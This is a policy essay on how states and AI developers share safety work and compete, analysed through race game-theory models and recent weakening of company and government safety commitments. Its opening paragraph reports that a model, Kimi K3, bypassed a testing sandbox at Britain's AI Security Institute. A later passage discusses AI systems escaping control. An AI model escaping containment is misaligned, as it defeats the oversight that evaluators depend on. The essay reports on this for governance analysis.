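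Testing is partly a summed effort. If the British institute tests for hacking abilities and another country's institute tests whether models can help with pathogens, their results add up, but two institutes running the same test add much less. A country can also test another country's models without an agreement. Researchers cited by The Standard say that in August 2026 Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, bypassed a testing sandbox at Britain's AI Security Institute. A sandbox is a closed environment meant to keep a model away from other systems. Everyone can learn from that finding, but it makes people safer only if Moonshot or the model's users act on it.

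### Sharing safety research without sharing capability

If safety techniques are best-shot goods, the obvious policy is for the leading country to give them away, but Blomquist and colleagues see a difficulty they call the "safety-capability paradox". Many safety measures require advanced technical ability, and work on them can also make AI systems more powerful. Interpretability research, which studies how a model arrives at its answers, may help developers supervise a model but also help them build riskier applications.

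They list some work that developers can separate from capabilities:

- tools that detect harmful or discriminatory content
- protocols for testing safety
- plans for responding to incidents
- tools for auditing and explaining a model's behaviour
- shutdown mechanisms and controls on access

They consider other work closely tied to capabilities. This includes research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), evaluations that require sophisticated AI reasoning, reliability improvements, and scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems as they become more capable).

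The line between these lists is unclear. Interpretability is the paper's main example of entangled work, yet the paper later includes interpretability tools among the work that might be credibly separable, and tools for explaining a model's behaviour are also on the separable list. The paper does not measure how much any particular safety result has advanced capabilities, so the paradox is plausible, but its size is unknown.

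In the earlier example, suppose a shared safety technique raises the careless state's chance of preventing a disaster from 0.4 to 0.5 for each dangerous model. If the technique also enables that state to build two such models instead of one, its chance of containing both is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, assuming independence. Sharing the technique would then have made everyone less safe, since 0.25 is lower than the original 0.4.

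Entanglement can also help, because a company has a commercial reason to adopt a safety technique that makes its product more reliable, even if its government requires nothing. A safety measure with no commercial benefit is less dangerous to share, but a careless developer is less likely to adopt it unless required to. The techniques most useful to that developer may be the ones security officials would most like to keep secret.

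Blomquist and colleagues suggest sharing methods through trusted intermediaries, or disclosing their principles while withholding sensitive details. Shutdown mechanisms and plans for handling incidents seem good candidates for open publication. The case for publishing alignment research is harder to make and depends on whether it would make a rival more careful or only faster. Blomquist and colleagues also warn against safety-washing, in which developers present capability advances as safety advances. A government that funds anything labelled safety research could end up funding the capabilities race.

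### Rules that spread through markets

A country can also influence foreign developers by regulating what they sell there. If its market is large enough, companies may apply its rules everywhere because that is cheaper than maintaining different versions. This is called the Brussels effect, after the seat of the EU's main institutions. Through it, one careful regulator could raise the safety standards of developers abroad without a treaty.

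The best test case is the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models. Signing is voluntary, but companies must meet their legal duties under the AI Act whether or not they sign. According to the European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), signatories get a simpler way to comply, and the Commission focuses on checking whether they follow the code. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that they could also expect smaller fines.

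Most leading American developers signed the code. Kroet (2025) counted some 26 companies among the first signatories. In September 2026, the list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* had 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French company Mistral AI. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta, which had declined to sign in 2025, was not on the list, and neither were Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek or any other well-known Chinese developer.

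Meta does not seem to object to European codes in general, since it signed a separate EU code on labelling AI-generated content. CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories* (2026) reports about 190 signatories to that code by the end of July. According to Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要* (2026), a Chinese commentary, the major Chinese model developers stayed out of this code too, and the computer maker Lenovo is the only Chinese-funded company named on the list. The commentary argues that signing might bring Chinese developers into conflict with Chinese limits on sending advanced models abroad, while staying out means higher compliance costs and less say over the rules.

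The list of signatories is limited evidence of a Brussels effect, because a company can sign the code and take extra precautions only for Europe, and one that refuses may still comply with the Act. A stronger argument is that a developer usually trains a model once and sells it in many countries. If European rules lead it to test the model for dangerous abilities, customers elsewhere benefit from the same test. Labels and privacy settings are easier to change from one country to another, so European rules on them are less likely to protect people elsewhere.

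There is little direct evidence that one country's safety effort protects other countries. Daws (2026) reports in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that OpenAI has explained how its safety, security and transparency work fits the code. This is the company's own account, and it doesn't show whether OpenAI changed anything because of the code. Better evidence would be a developer running the European tests on a model it did not sell in Europe, or tightening its precautions worldwide soon after the rules took effect.

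The Medicare intrusion happened almost a year after OpenAI signed the code. But the Commission could enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models only from August 2026, and the Act may not apply to internal tests like that one. The case therefore does not refute the Brussels effect. It does suggest that the effect is weakest before a product exists, because market rules influence products most, and some of the most worrying incidents have happened at that stage.

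Developers' home governments may also resist. Bertuzzi reported that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. If Washington helped its companies resist European rules, the EU could still keep their products out of its market, but that would not prevent their release elsewhere.

### Development that moves to laxer places

Strict rules could also drive AI developers to move their activities to places with lighter rules, which Blomquist and colleagues call "regulatory flight". They name it as a danger when safety depends on countries' combined efforts, but give no example of a developer that has moved. A similar problem in environmental policy is better documented. Barrett describes trade leakage, in which pollution limits raise costs for a country's industry, production shifts to countries without such limits, and emissions rise there.

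Relocating a frontier AI company looks difficult because it would need chips, electricity and specialists, which are concentrated in the United States and China. A small developer that adapts an open-weight model could move much more easily. Large companies also have easier options than moving, such as running a risky test abroad or withholding a model from a strict market. A country where a model is withheld loses the model's benefits but is still exposed to its cross-border risks.

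Customers can switch to foreign models even if developers don't relocate. Huxiu, citing the Financial Times, reports that more European companies are using Chinese models, and that Washington's suspension of foreigners' access to Anthropic's models in June made them wary of American suppliers. Siemens is building Alibaba's Qwen models into some of its industrial software. Price is another reason to switch. Floxy, an Estonian company, cut the cost of running its AI by about 92 per cent by moving to a DeepSeek model. The low price might have been enough without the American restriction, and a few companies' choices do not establish a trend. Still, the case suggests that a country that restricts access to its own models may lose influence over which models others use.

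Whether such a shift lowers safety depends on where the customers go. China has safety measures of its own. A policy issued in May requires developers of AI agents to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour, and regulators are drafting a mandatory safety standard. *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that 20 organisations, including Alibaba, Huawei, Tencent and Xiaomi, launched a voluntary pact on agents in November. The pact includes stronger security but also faster deployment of agents in industry. So although Alibaba is absent from the European code, it has made some commitments.

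The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out chemicals harmful to the ozone layer, gave producers much less reason to move to countries with weaker rules. Its members restricted trade with countries that stayed outside, and from 1990 they compensated developing countries for the cost of complying. A jurisdiction with a market as large as the EU's could try something similar alone by refusing models from developers anywhere that fall below its standards. This would be harder to enforce for AI than for chemicals, because a company in the EU can download an open-weight model without anything passing through customs.

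## Why might a state that fears disaster still race, and when would it hold back alone?

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives an example of how a state can knowingly risk a disaster that it fears. Suppose the American government believes it could soon build superintelligence, but with a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it and putting human survival at risk. If it holds back, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build the system, and it considers the resulting Chinese military dominance as bad as loss of control. A government that cares above all about its own survival will go ahead, because that is the smaller risk.

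The decision depends on how the government ranks the two outcomes. The physicist Arthur Compton ranked them differently when he discussed the possibility that the first atomic test would destroy the atmosphere. He thought it better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk the end of mankind. The decision also depends on the 20 per cent chance of a Chinese system. If an agreement cut that chance to 5 per cent, the same government would do better to hold back.

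The example assumes, like the argument against national strategies, that precautions slow a state down and that states fear falling behind. Game theorists have built models on these assumptions. The models cannot show whether real governments behave this way, but they show how reckless governments would be if they did, and when a state would hold back even though its rival did not.

### A race between teams that can cut corners

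*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that much later work builds on. In it, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c, with every value between 0 and μ equally likely. Each then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. The team with the highest c − s wins, so taking more precautions lowers a team's chance of finishing first.

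The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, regardless of the other teams' precautions. A team receives 1 if it builds a successful AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing only its own. Assume first that nobody knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth se more to it than a rival's win, so it gains εse/μ. But it would have won anyway in one case out of n, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely by ε, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost are equal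 when

s = μ/(en)

as long as μ is below en. If μ is higher, capability matters so much more than corner-cutting that every team chooses complete safety.

With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 1, both choose a safety level of s = 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams, s falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80 per cent. If there are two teams and enmity is halved to e = 0.5, both choose complete safety (s = 1).

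These figures are for teams that consider a rival's victory as bad as a catastrophe. A state might instead value winning at 1, losing at −1 and a disaster at −9. Losing would be 2 points worse than winning, while a disaster would be 10 points worse, which corresponds to e = 0.2. Two such states with μ = 1 and no information would take no risk.

Information usually makes the result worse. The table gives the chance of disaster for two teams, calculated from the paper's formulas.

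| Situation | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| High enmity, corner-cutting matters a lot (e = 1, μ = 1) | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Moderate enmity (e = 0.5, μ = 1) | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| High enmity, capability matters more (e = 1, μ = 3) | 0% | 15% | 30% |

A team that learns it is weak is unlikely to win if it is careful, so it takes risks. If both teams are weak, the winner will be one that took risks. When both teams' capabilities are public, the stronger team's safety level is its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1, so a narrow lead leaves almost no room for precautions. In the last row, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge because two teams are more likely to be close in capability than to both be weak.

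Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI developers in 2013 were close to the case without information, since nobody knew how hard the task was. Companies now publish test scores for most new models, so the other two columns are probably more realistic. Armstrong and colleagues recommend reducing enmity, for example through joint projects or shared discoveries, and encouraging teams to merge.

### What happens if a law binds only one side

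In the model, every team freely chooses its level of safety. A national safety law takes that choice away from one country's developers but not from its rival's. Armstrong and colleagues do not consider this case, so the figures in this part come from an extension of their model.

Suppose a law holds one of the two teams to s = 1, with e = 1, μ = 1 and no information. The free team, whose safety level is s, now wins unless its capability is lower by more than 1 − s. Its chance of winning is 1 − s²/2 and its expected payoff is s(1 − s²/2), which is highest at s ≈ 0.82. The free team therefore chooses to be much more careful than before, because its opponent is easier to beat and it can win often enough without taking large risks. The chance of disaster falls from 50 per cent to about 12 per cent.

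The law even benefits the team it binds. That team's chance of finishing first falls from a half to a third, but without the law, half of its wins would have ended in disaster. Its expected payoff rises from 0.25 to 0.33.

The bound team would still prefer to be free of the law, because with the rival's safety at 0.82, it could raise its payoff to about 0.43 by lowering its own safety to about 0.70. The rival would then have a reason to cut its precautions too, and both safety levels would fall back towards 0.5. A promise to be careful is therefore worth less than a law that the government cannot easily relax when the race tightens.

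The result is less encouraging for the country that passes the law when there are more teams or better information. If a law binds one of five teams, the other four race one another almost as before, and the chance of disaster falls only from 80 to about 75 per cent. If there are two teams and both capabilities are public, the team not bound by the law can calculate exactly how much safety it must give up to win, and it always wins. The chance of disaster still falls from 67 to about 17 per cent, but the bound team's payoff falls from 0.17 to zero.

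### When a state would pause alone

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask when self-interest would lead a state to stop pursuing superintelligence. In their model, two states each choose to race or pause. If a state wins, its system stays under control with probability s, which is 0.85 for a racing state and 1 for a pausing state.

A safe victory is worth 1 to a state and a safe defeat is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. Loss of control is worth −C to each state. If C = 2, losing control is twice as bad as a safe victory is good. P is a state's chance of winning if both make the same choice. It depends on the size of the lead and on σ, which measures technological uncertainty. The larger σ is, the more easily luck can overturn a lead.

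Racing against a pausing rival multiplies a state's odds of winning by exp(B), where exp is the exponential function and B = (1 − s)/σ. A state whose rival pauses does best to pause as well if

C ≥ (W/(1 − s)) × (1 − exp(−B)) × (1 − P) − 1

If the rival races, pausing is the better choice only if

C ≥ (sW/(1 − s)) × (exp(B) − 1) × (1 − P) − 1

Both thresholds rise with the winner's advantage. They also rise as the state's own chance of winning falls, so a laggard must fear catastrophe more than a leader before it will pause. The table applies the formulas with W = 1 and σ = 0.1. In the last two rows, one state leads by 0.2 on the model's scale, which gives it an 88 per cent chance of winning if both states make the same choice.

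| State | C needed to pause if the rival pauses | C needed to pause if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two equal states | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Leader | 0 (it always pauses) | 1.35 |
| Laggard | 3.6 | 16.4 |

If two equally matched states each consider the catastrophe less than 1.6 times as bad as victory is good, both race. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, each wants to do whatever the other does, so they may both pause or both race. A state holds back alone only above 8.9 times.

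A clear leader holds back much more readily. If C is between about 1.35 and 3.6, the leader pauses even though the laggard races. The leader still has a 62 per cent chance of winning, and the chance of catastrophe is about 5.7 per cent, compared with 15 per cent if both race. Above 3.6 the laggard pauses too, even without a treaty, because it can work out that the leader will.

More uncertainty about the technology makes pausing easier. If σ is 0.2 instead of 0.1, the thresholds for equal states drop to about 0.8 and 2.2, because a sprint is less likely to bring victory. Reducing the winner's advantage to 0.7 has a similar effect if the rival pauses, but a state would still need a C of about 5.9 to pause while its rival raced.

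These results depend heavily on what "pause" means. In the formulas a pausing state can still win, so it is really continuing with great care. Suppose instead that it stopped completely and could not win. Its rival, still racing, would then win for certain, with a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. If both raced, the chance of catastrophe would be the same but the state might win, so no value of C, however large, would make it stop alone. It could have a reason to stop only if two racers were more dangerous than one.

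*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similarly bleak result with a model in which firms decide when to invest and deploy. In the model's "suicide region", competition pushes firms to deploy as fast as possible even though they expect to lose by doing so. Competitors in the model always deploy sooner than a planner acting for society would.

The 15 per cent figure is also a loose estimate. Roussel and colleagues derive it from surveys, including a large one of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues and an older one that put the chance of bad or extremely bad outcomes at 31 per cent. None of these surveys measured how likely a racing state would be to lose control of superintelligence.

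Changing the risk figure changes both how dangerous the race is and how much speed a state gains by racing. With a 5 per cent risk, the thresholds for equal states are about 2.9 for a joint pause and 5.2 for a lone pause. With a 30 per cent risk, they are about 0.6 and 21. A more dangerous race makes a joint pause easier and a lone pause much harder, but only because the model assumes that the most reckless developer is also by far the fastest. If most of the danger came from skipping a few quick tests, a careful state would lose little speed.

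Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that they treat each state as a single player and the race as a single decision. An American president faces elections every four years, and short-term political aims may conflict with the country's long-term interest. Their evidence that governments increasingly fear loss of control consists of open letters, opinion polls and the creation of safety institutes. This shows that concern has spread, but not that any government considers catastrophe 1.6 or 8.9 times as bad as victory is good. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be safe.

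### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

Two equal states can face either a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma, depending on how much they fear catastrophe. In a prisoner's dilemma, each state gains by racing whatever the other does, even though both would prefer joint restraint to a joint race. A rival's promise of restraint is therefore useless. In a trust dilemma, each state prefers restraint if the other is restrained but fears being the only one, so a credible promise may be enough to prevent a race.

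In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two identical countries that share a view of the benefits and dangers. The countries choose at the same time between a baseline strategy and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risks. If the benefit of being first exceeds the perceived risks of haste, both are likely to accelerate. If the perceived risks are greater, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable.

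Abraham and colleagues assume that exactly one country will build artificial general intelligence (AGI). An agreement not to build it is therefore impossible in their model, and cooperation can at most lead to a more careful pace. This makes the model more useful for judging agreements on testing or speed than for judging a moratorium. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also for RAND, extends a race model to risks that accumulate, such as misuse and the spread of dangerous systems, and finds that these could create conditions for cooperation.

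In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) start with payoffs they attribute to supporters of a race, then revise them. Katzke and Futerman propose a third set. The table shows what one state receives in each case. The numbers are illustrative, and their order matters more than their size.

| Outcome for a state | Supporters of racing, according to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum | Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's revision | Katzke and Futerman |
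|---|---|---|---|
| Neither state races | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| It races alone | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The payoffs in the first column form a prisoner's dilemma, because a state scores one point more by racing than by holding back if its rival holds back, and two points more if its rival races. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the value of a mutual race because it makes catastrophes more likely, including a preventive war started by a state that fears defeat. They lower the value of racing alone because the winner might not gain lasting dominance, since rivals could steal or copy its models or sabotage its data centres.

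They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. Yet on their revised numbers, a state still does as well by racing as by holding back if its rival holds back, and better if its rival races, so a state with the slightest doubt about its rival would race. Their case for restraint needs something more. They suggest that human extinction might be much worse than a rival's dominance, that cooperation brings benefits of its own, and that a state can influence what its rival does.

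Katzke and Futerman's numbers produce a trust dilemma. If the rival holds back, a state gets 10 from restraint and 2 from racing. If the rival races, it gets nothing from restraint and 1 from racing. A state with these payoffs should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will do the same. This is why Katzke and Futerman claim that verification, or checking that the other party keeps an agreement, need not be perfect. But the claim is sensitive to the payoffs. If joint restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, the chance would have to be more than one in two.

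*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, works out where one dilemma turns into the other. Let V be the value of winning, D the cost of a disaster and p the probability that building the system causes one. If nobody builds it, nothing changes. A state whose rival holds back then gains by building only if (1 − p)V is greater than pD. The race becomes a trust dilemma once

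p > V/(V + D)

If disaster is as bad as winning is good, a state would hold back alone only if the probability of disaster exceeds 50 per cent. That threshold falls to 10 per cent if disaster is nine times as bad, and to 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad.

The cost of losing does not appear in this formula, since a state cannot lose to a rival that holds back, but it does affect how much trust a state needs. Suppose V is 1, D is 9, p is 20 per cent, and each state has an equal chance of winning a mutual race. If defeat is as bad as victory is good, a state should hold back once it thinks its rival is at least 44 per cent likely to do so. If defeat is five times as bad, the figure rises to 71 per cent. This extension of the essay's model suggests that a government terrified of defeat could still rationally keep an agreement, but would need stronger evidence that its rival was keeping it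 too.

A reader of the essay objected that winning might be as good as disaster is bad, for instance to people who expect superintelligence to let them live almost forever. The author replied that government leaders do not seem to think this way, though company chiefs might. Anyone who did would not prefer joint restraint until the probability of disaster was close to 50 per cent. The two states may also disagree about the danger, so that one is in a trust dilemma and the other in a prisoner's dilemma. The second will then race whatever the first promises, and the first will want to race as well.

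Public remarks reveal little about which dilemma governments think they face. When Bessent says that the United States cannot pause because China won't, he is predicting that China will keep racing, and racing is the best response to that in both dilemmas. A government would give stronger evidence by saying what it would do if it were sure that the other side had stopped.

### Does racing defeat itself?

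Katzke and Futerman accept two beliefs that motivate a race to superintelligence. One is that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, and the other is that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. They argue that if both are true, a racing state must overcome three dangers before it can enjoy its victory:

- **War.** A nuclear-armed rival that expects to lose its ability to retaliate has a reason to attack data centres and chip factories before the system is ready.
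- **Loss of control.** A system that could defeat the armed forces of great powers would also threaten its own developer if it escaped control. Such an advantage would probably require very rapid progress, which leaves little time to develop methods of control.
- **Concentration of power.** Whoever controlled the system would have the same advantage over fellow citizens as over foreign armies, and a democracy might not survive its own victory.

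A state could not easily race in secret, because a superintelligence project would need huge data centres that foreign governments could observe. If spies can steal the project's results, rivals keep pace and the state gains little from racing. Otherwise, rivals may turn to force. A rival might refrain from force if it thought it could win the race, but the race would then be so close that neither side could spare time for safety.

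The argument works best against people who expect a single breakthrough to bring military supremacy. It is weaker if AI improves armies and economies gradually. Rivals would then have less reason to attack, and there would be more time to develop control methods, so states could compete for economic advantage without expecting disaster. Katzke and Futerman themselves distinguish a race to superintelligence from the pursuit of a general technological lead. They think governments could tell them apart because a superintelligence project would need the very largest data centres, though they admit that more efficient training methods could make this harder. A state pursuing a general lead might also end up racing to superintelligence without deciding to.

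Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that racing can be self-fulfilling. A state that races convinces its rival that restraint is dangerous, and so creates the threat it wanted to guard against. In July 2025 they thought that no race to AGI was under way. Governments were investing relatively little in frontier systems, researchers still moved between countries, and many frontier models were open-weight. Since then Washington has tightened its chip controls and said openly that it must not lose its lead. Chinese companies still publish many open-weight models, which would be odd in an all-out race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race, because they consider such certainty unrealistic.

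Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that supporters of racing argue that alignment research depends on progress in frontier AI, because researchers need powerful systems to study and may use them as assistants. If so, a slower race would also slow safety research. This suggests that precautions and speed conflict less than the models assume, but it doesn't show that safety research would keep up with capabilities when developers are short of time.

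### Knowing how close the rival is

Armstrong and colleagues warn that information makes races more dangerous. If so, national testing institutes could add to the danger by publishing what models can do. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, find that information has this effect only under certain conditions.

In their model, two states again trade safety for performance, but the better performer does not always win. Its chance of winning depends on m, the decisiveness of the race. If m is 0, each state has a 50 per cent chance, whatever its performance. With a performance lead of 0.2, a state has a 55 per cent chance of winning if m is 1 and a 77 per cent chance if m is 6. When m is low, cutting corners adds little to a state's chance of winning, and both states stay careful. Risk usually rises with m, because each small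 advantage matters more.

Emery-Xu and colleagues confirm that states take the fewest risks when they don't know their own capability. Real governments usually know their own, so the practical question is whether they should also know their rival's. States that discover they are far apart in capability compete less, while those that discover they are close compete harder. In the paper's main example, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge until m reaches about 6, and more dangerous above that.

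Historical cases illustrate how information about a rival's progress can either restrain a race or intensify it. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union exaggerated its stock of intercontinental missiles, and the US Air Force privately believed that it was far behind. The United States responded by building missiles rapidly. By 1961 it had 40 and learned that the Soviet Union had only four. Better information might have prevented the build-up. But information intensified the race after the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in October 1957. The Americans saw how close the race was, gave their own programme priority and launched a satellite four months later. South Africa hid its nuclear weapons programme from rivals and did not provoke a race.

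The atomic bomb illustrates decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries still published important results. By 1942, American officials were much surer that a bomb was possible and of how long it would take. Spending rose sharply, and the Americans went ahead with the first test although the physicist Edward Teller had feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere.

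These cases make the theory plausible but do not test it, because they were chosen as illustrations and differed in many other ways. The space race is a particularly weak parallel for AI because a failed satellite launch did not endanger the whole world.

If AI resembles the early atomic bomb project, when nobody was sure which investments would work, publishing the results of national tests should make the race safer. But if developers know that more chips and data reliably produce a better AI model, publishing the results could show two close rivals exactly how much safety to give up. In a plain-language summary, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager recommend openness at least in the early, uncertain stages, and warn against relying too heavily on any one model of the race, including their own.

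They also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser's system is dangerous too, a state's own precautions protect it less, so it has less reason to take them. Weak states become somewhat more careful, because their conduct now matters even if they lose. But strong states become less careful, and this effect is larger, so the overall risk rises. This version seems closer to AI than a race that ends with the first success, since a company that finishes second can still release its model.

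### Why safer technology can raise the risk

Safety research can also make states more willing to use dangerous technologies, an effect called risk compensation. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, analyses states that decide whether to deploy a technology before they have learned to make it safe. It finds that making the riskiest technologies safer may do less good than expected, or even increase the danger, if states were previously too cautious to use them.

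Suppose a state can deploy a powerful system with a 20 per cent chance of disaster or a modest one with a 5 per cent chance, and it chooses the modest one because it won't accept a 20 per cent risk. Researchers then reduce the danger of the powerful system to 12 per cent, which the state will accept to get ahead. It switches, and the chance of disaster rises from 5 to 12 per cent. If the researchers had reduced the danger to 3 per cent, the switch would have made everyone safer. If the state had been using the powerful system all along, any reduction in its danger would have made everyone safer.

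Risk compensation can occur even if a safety technique adds nothing to a model's abilities, because the technique makes existing abilities more tempting to use. It is therefore a separate problem from safety research making AI more capable. A government that shares such a technique with a rival needs to consider whether the rival has been holding back out of fear. If it has, a partial improvement in safety may be worse than none.

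The paper also qualifies the idea that a close race is the most dangerous kind. If enmity is moderate, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard does not use the risky technology until it has caught up. If enmity is high and the laggard is closer behind, it is willing to use the technology despite the risk, and the shared risk falls once it catches up. Roussel and colleagues model a similar danger, in which the leader pauses and the laggard races because racing is its only chance.

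A policy that slows a hostile rival could thus make the world safer or more dangerous, depending on how far behind it leaves the rival. American chip controls might put China so far behind that taking risks to catch up would be pointless. If the controls leave China only a little behind, they could encourage its developers to skip tests they would have run in an even race.

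## Has competition weakened AI safety rules in practice?

The race models predict that a developer or a state takes fewer precautions when a rival is close. Several AI safety rules have become weaker since 2024, but that alone does not confirm the prediction. Governments and companies also loosen rules to save money, to satisfy lobbyists or because they have come to doubt the danger. A loosened rule is good evidence of competitive pressure if it meets three conditions:

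1. Someone weakened or dropped a safety rule that they had adopted or promised.
2. The people who made the decision cited rivals.
3. Lobbying, cost and doubts about the danger explain the decision less well.

The second condition proves little by itself. Appeals to fear of China are persuasive in Washington, so a company that dislikes regulation for ordinary commercial reasons has a strong incentive to make them. It also matters who the rivals are. If American companies cut precautions for fear of one another, Congress could solve the problem with rules that bind them all, but it cannot bind a company in China.

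### Anthropic's promise to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk at an acceptable level. This promise, in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), did not depend on what other companies did. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the British research organisation GovAI, describes it as a commitment to pause.

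Anthropic rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026 and has revised it several times since. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations on its own. The difference is largest for security. If a model could replace the rare experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic thinks developers would probably need security close to the fourth of five levels defined by RAND researchers. For such a model, it plans to keep its own protections at least as strong as its current ones, which are below that level.

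Anthropic still promises to delay, but the promise now depends on competitors and covers only "highly capable" models, defined as those that could replace all of its research staff at a competitive cost or that help to double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
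| Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk | To match or exceed their precautions, with delays if necessary |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The table does not cover a close race against careless competitors, the situation that worries the game theorists most. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the commitments do not cover, and clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. That freedom is much weaker than a promise to pause, because it gives outsiders nothing to hold the company to.

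Anthropic says it changed the rule because of a "collective action problem". It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic admits that this has not happened yet, so it changed the rule because of harm it expected from competition.

Holden Karnofsky pushed for the change to Anthropic's policy and takes significant responsibility for it. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might if other developers did not make similar commitments. He concedes that the company had let people believe it was binding itself. A commenter on the post replies that the old text read as unconditional, so the move to a conditional promise is massive. In *Anthropic Responsible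 Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks that newspapers left a lot out when they blamed competitive pressure, but were not wrong.

Anthropic also had trouble applying its threshold for automating AI research. Two weeks before the rewrite, it reported that it was becoming hard to rule out with confidence that its models had crossed the threshold, and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. A promise tied to such a threshold is awkward to keep even for a company without rivals. This explains why Anthropic made its thresholds more flexible, but not why the promise to delay should lapse when the company loses its lead. Competition is the best explanation for that, so the case meets all three conditions.

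Anthropic did not cite competition as a reason for its earlier revisions. In October 2024 it extended the interval between its main safety assessments from three months to six, because frequent deadlines had led to hurried testing. In May 2025 it stopped requiring its security standard to withstand sophisticated insiders, arguing that the few employees able to steal a model did not add much to the risk. Competition may have influenced these changes, but Anthropic's stated reasons are plausible.

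OpenAI added a clause about rivals to its equivalent policy, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. It must also remain more protective than the other developer. Because the clause only permits OpenAI to relax its rules, it is weaker evidence that competition weakens safety rules than an actual relaxation would be. OpenAI also said in August 2026 that it would rewrite its safety rules. If every developer adopted such a clause and stayed only slightly more protective than the least careful one, standards would drift towards that developer's, even though no company had meant to match it.

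### Washington, Brussels and London

American federal policy seems at first to fit the prediction. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety." The following month, the government's standards agency removed "AI safety" from the skills it expected of partner scientists, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* In June the Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute and gave it a mission centred on innovation, and in July the White House published an AI Action Plan with a section on removing "red tape".

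Officials constantly cited rivals, but other motives are at least as visible. Kraus (2025) notes in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* that some Republicans regard "AI safety" as a euphemism for left-wing social policy, and that the administration also resents foreign regulation of American companies. The standards agency told its scientists to prioritize both competitiveness and reducing "ideological bias". Hostility to rules on bias and misinformation would probably have led to much of the same policy even without a Chinese AI industry.

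The administration was also less consistent than its speeches suggested. It kept human oversight and risk management for "high-impact" uses of AI in federal agencies, and told the renamed institute to evaluate frontier models for national security risks. In 2026 it went further, with the testing agreements of May, the executive order of June and the accord of 29 September. All of these rely on companies' consent, but they are more demanding than anything the federal government asked of developers in 2025.

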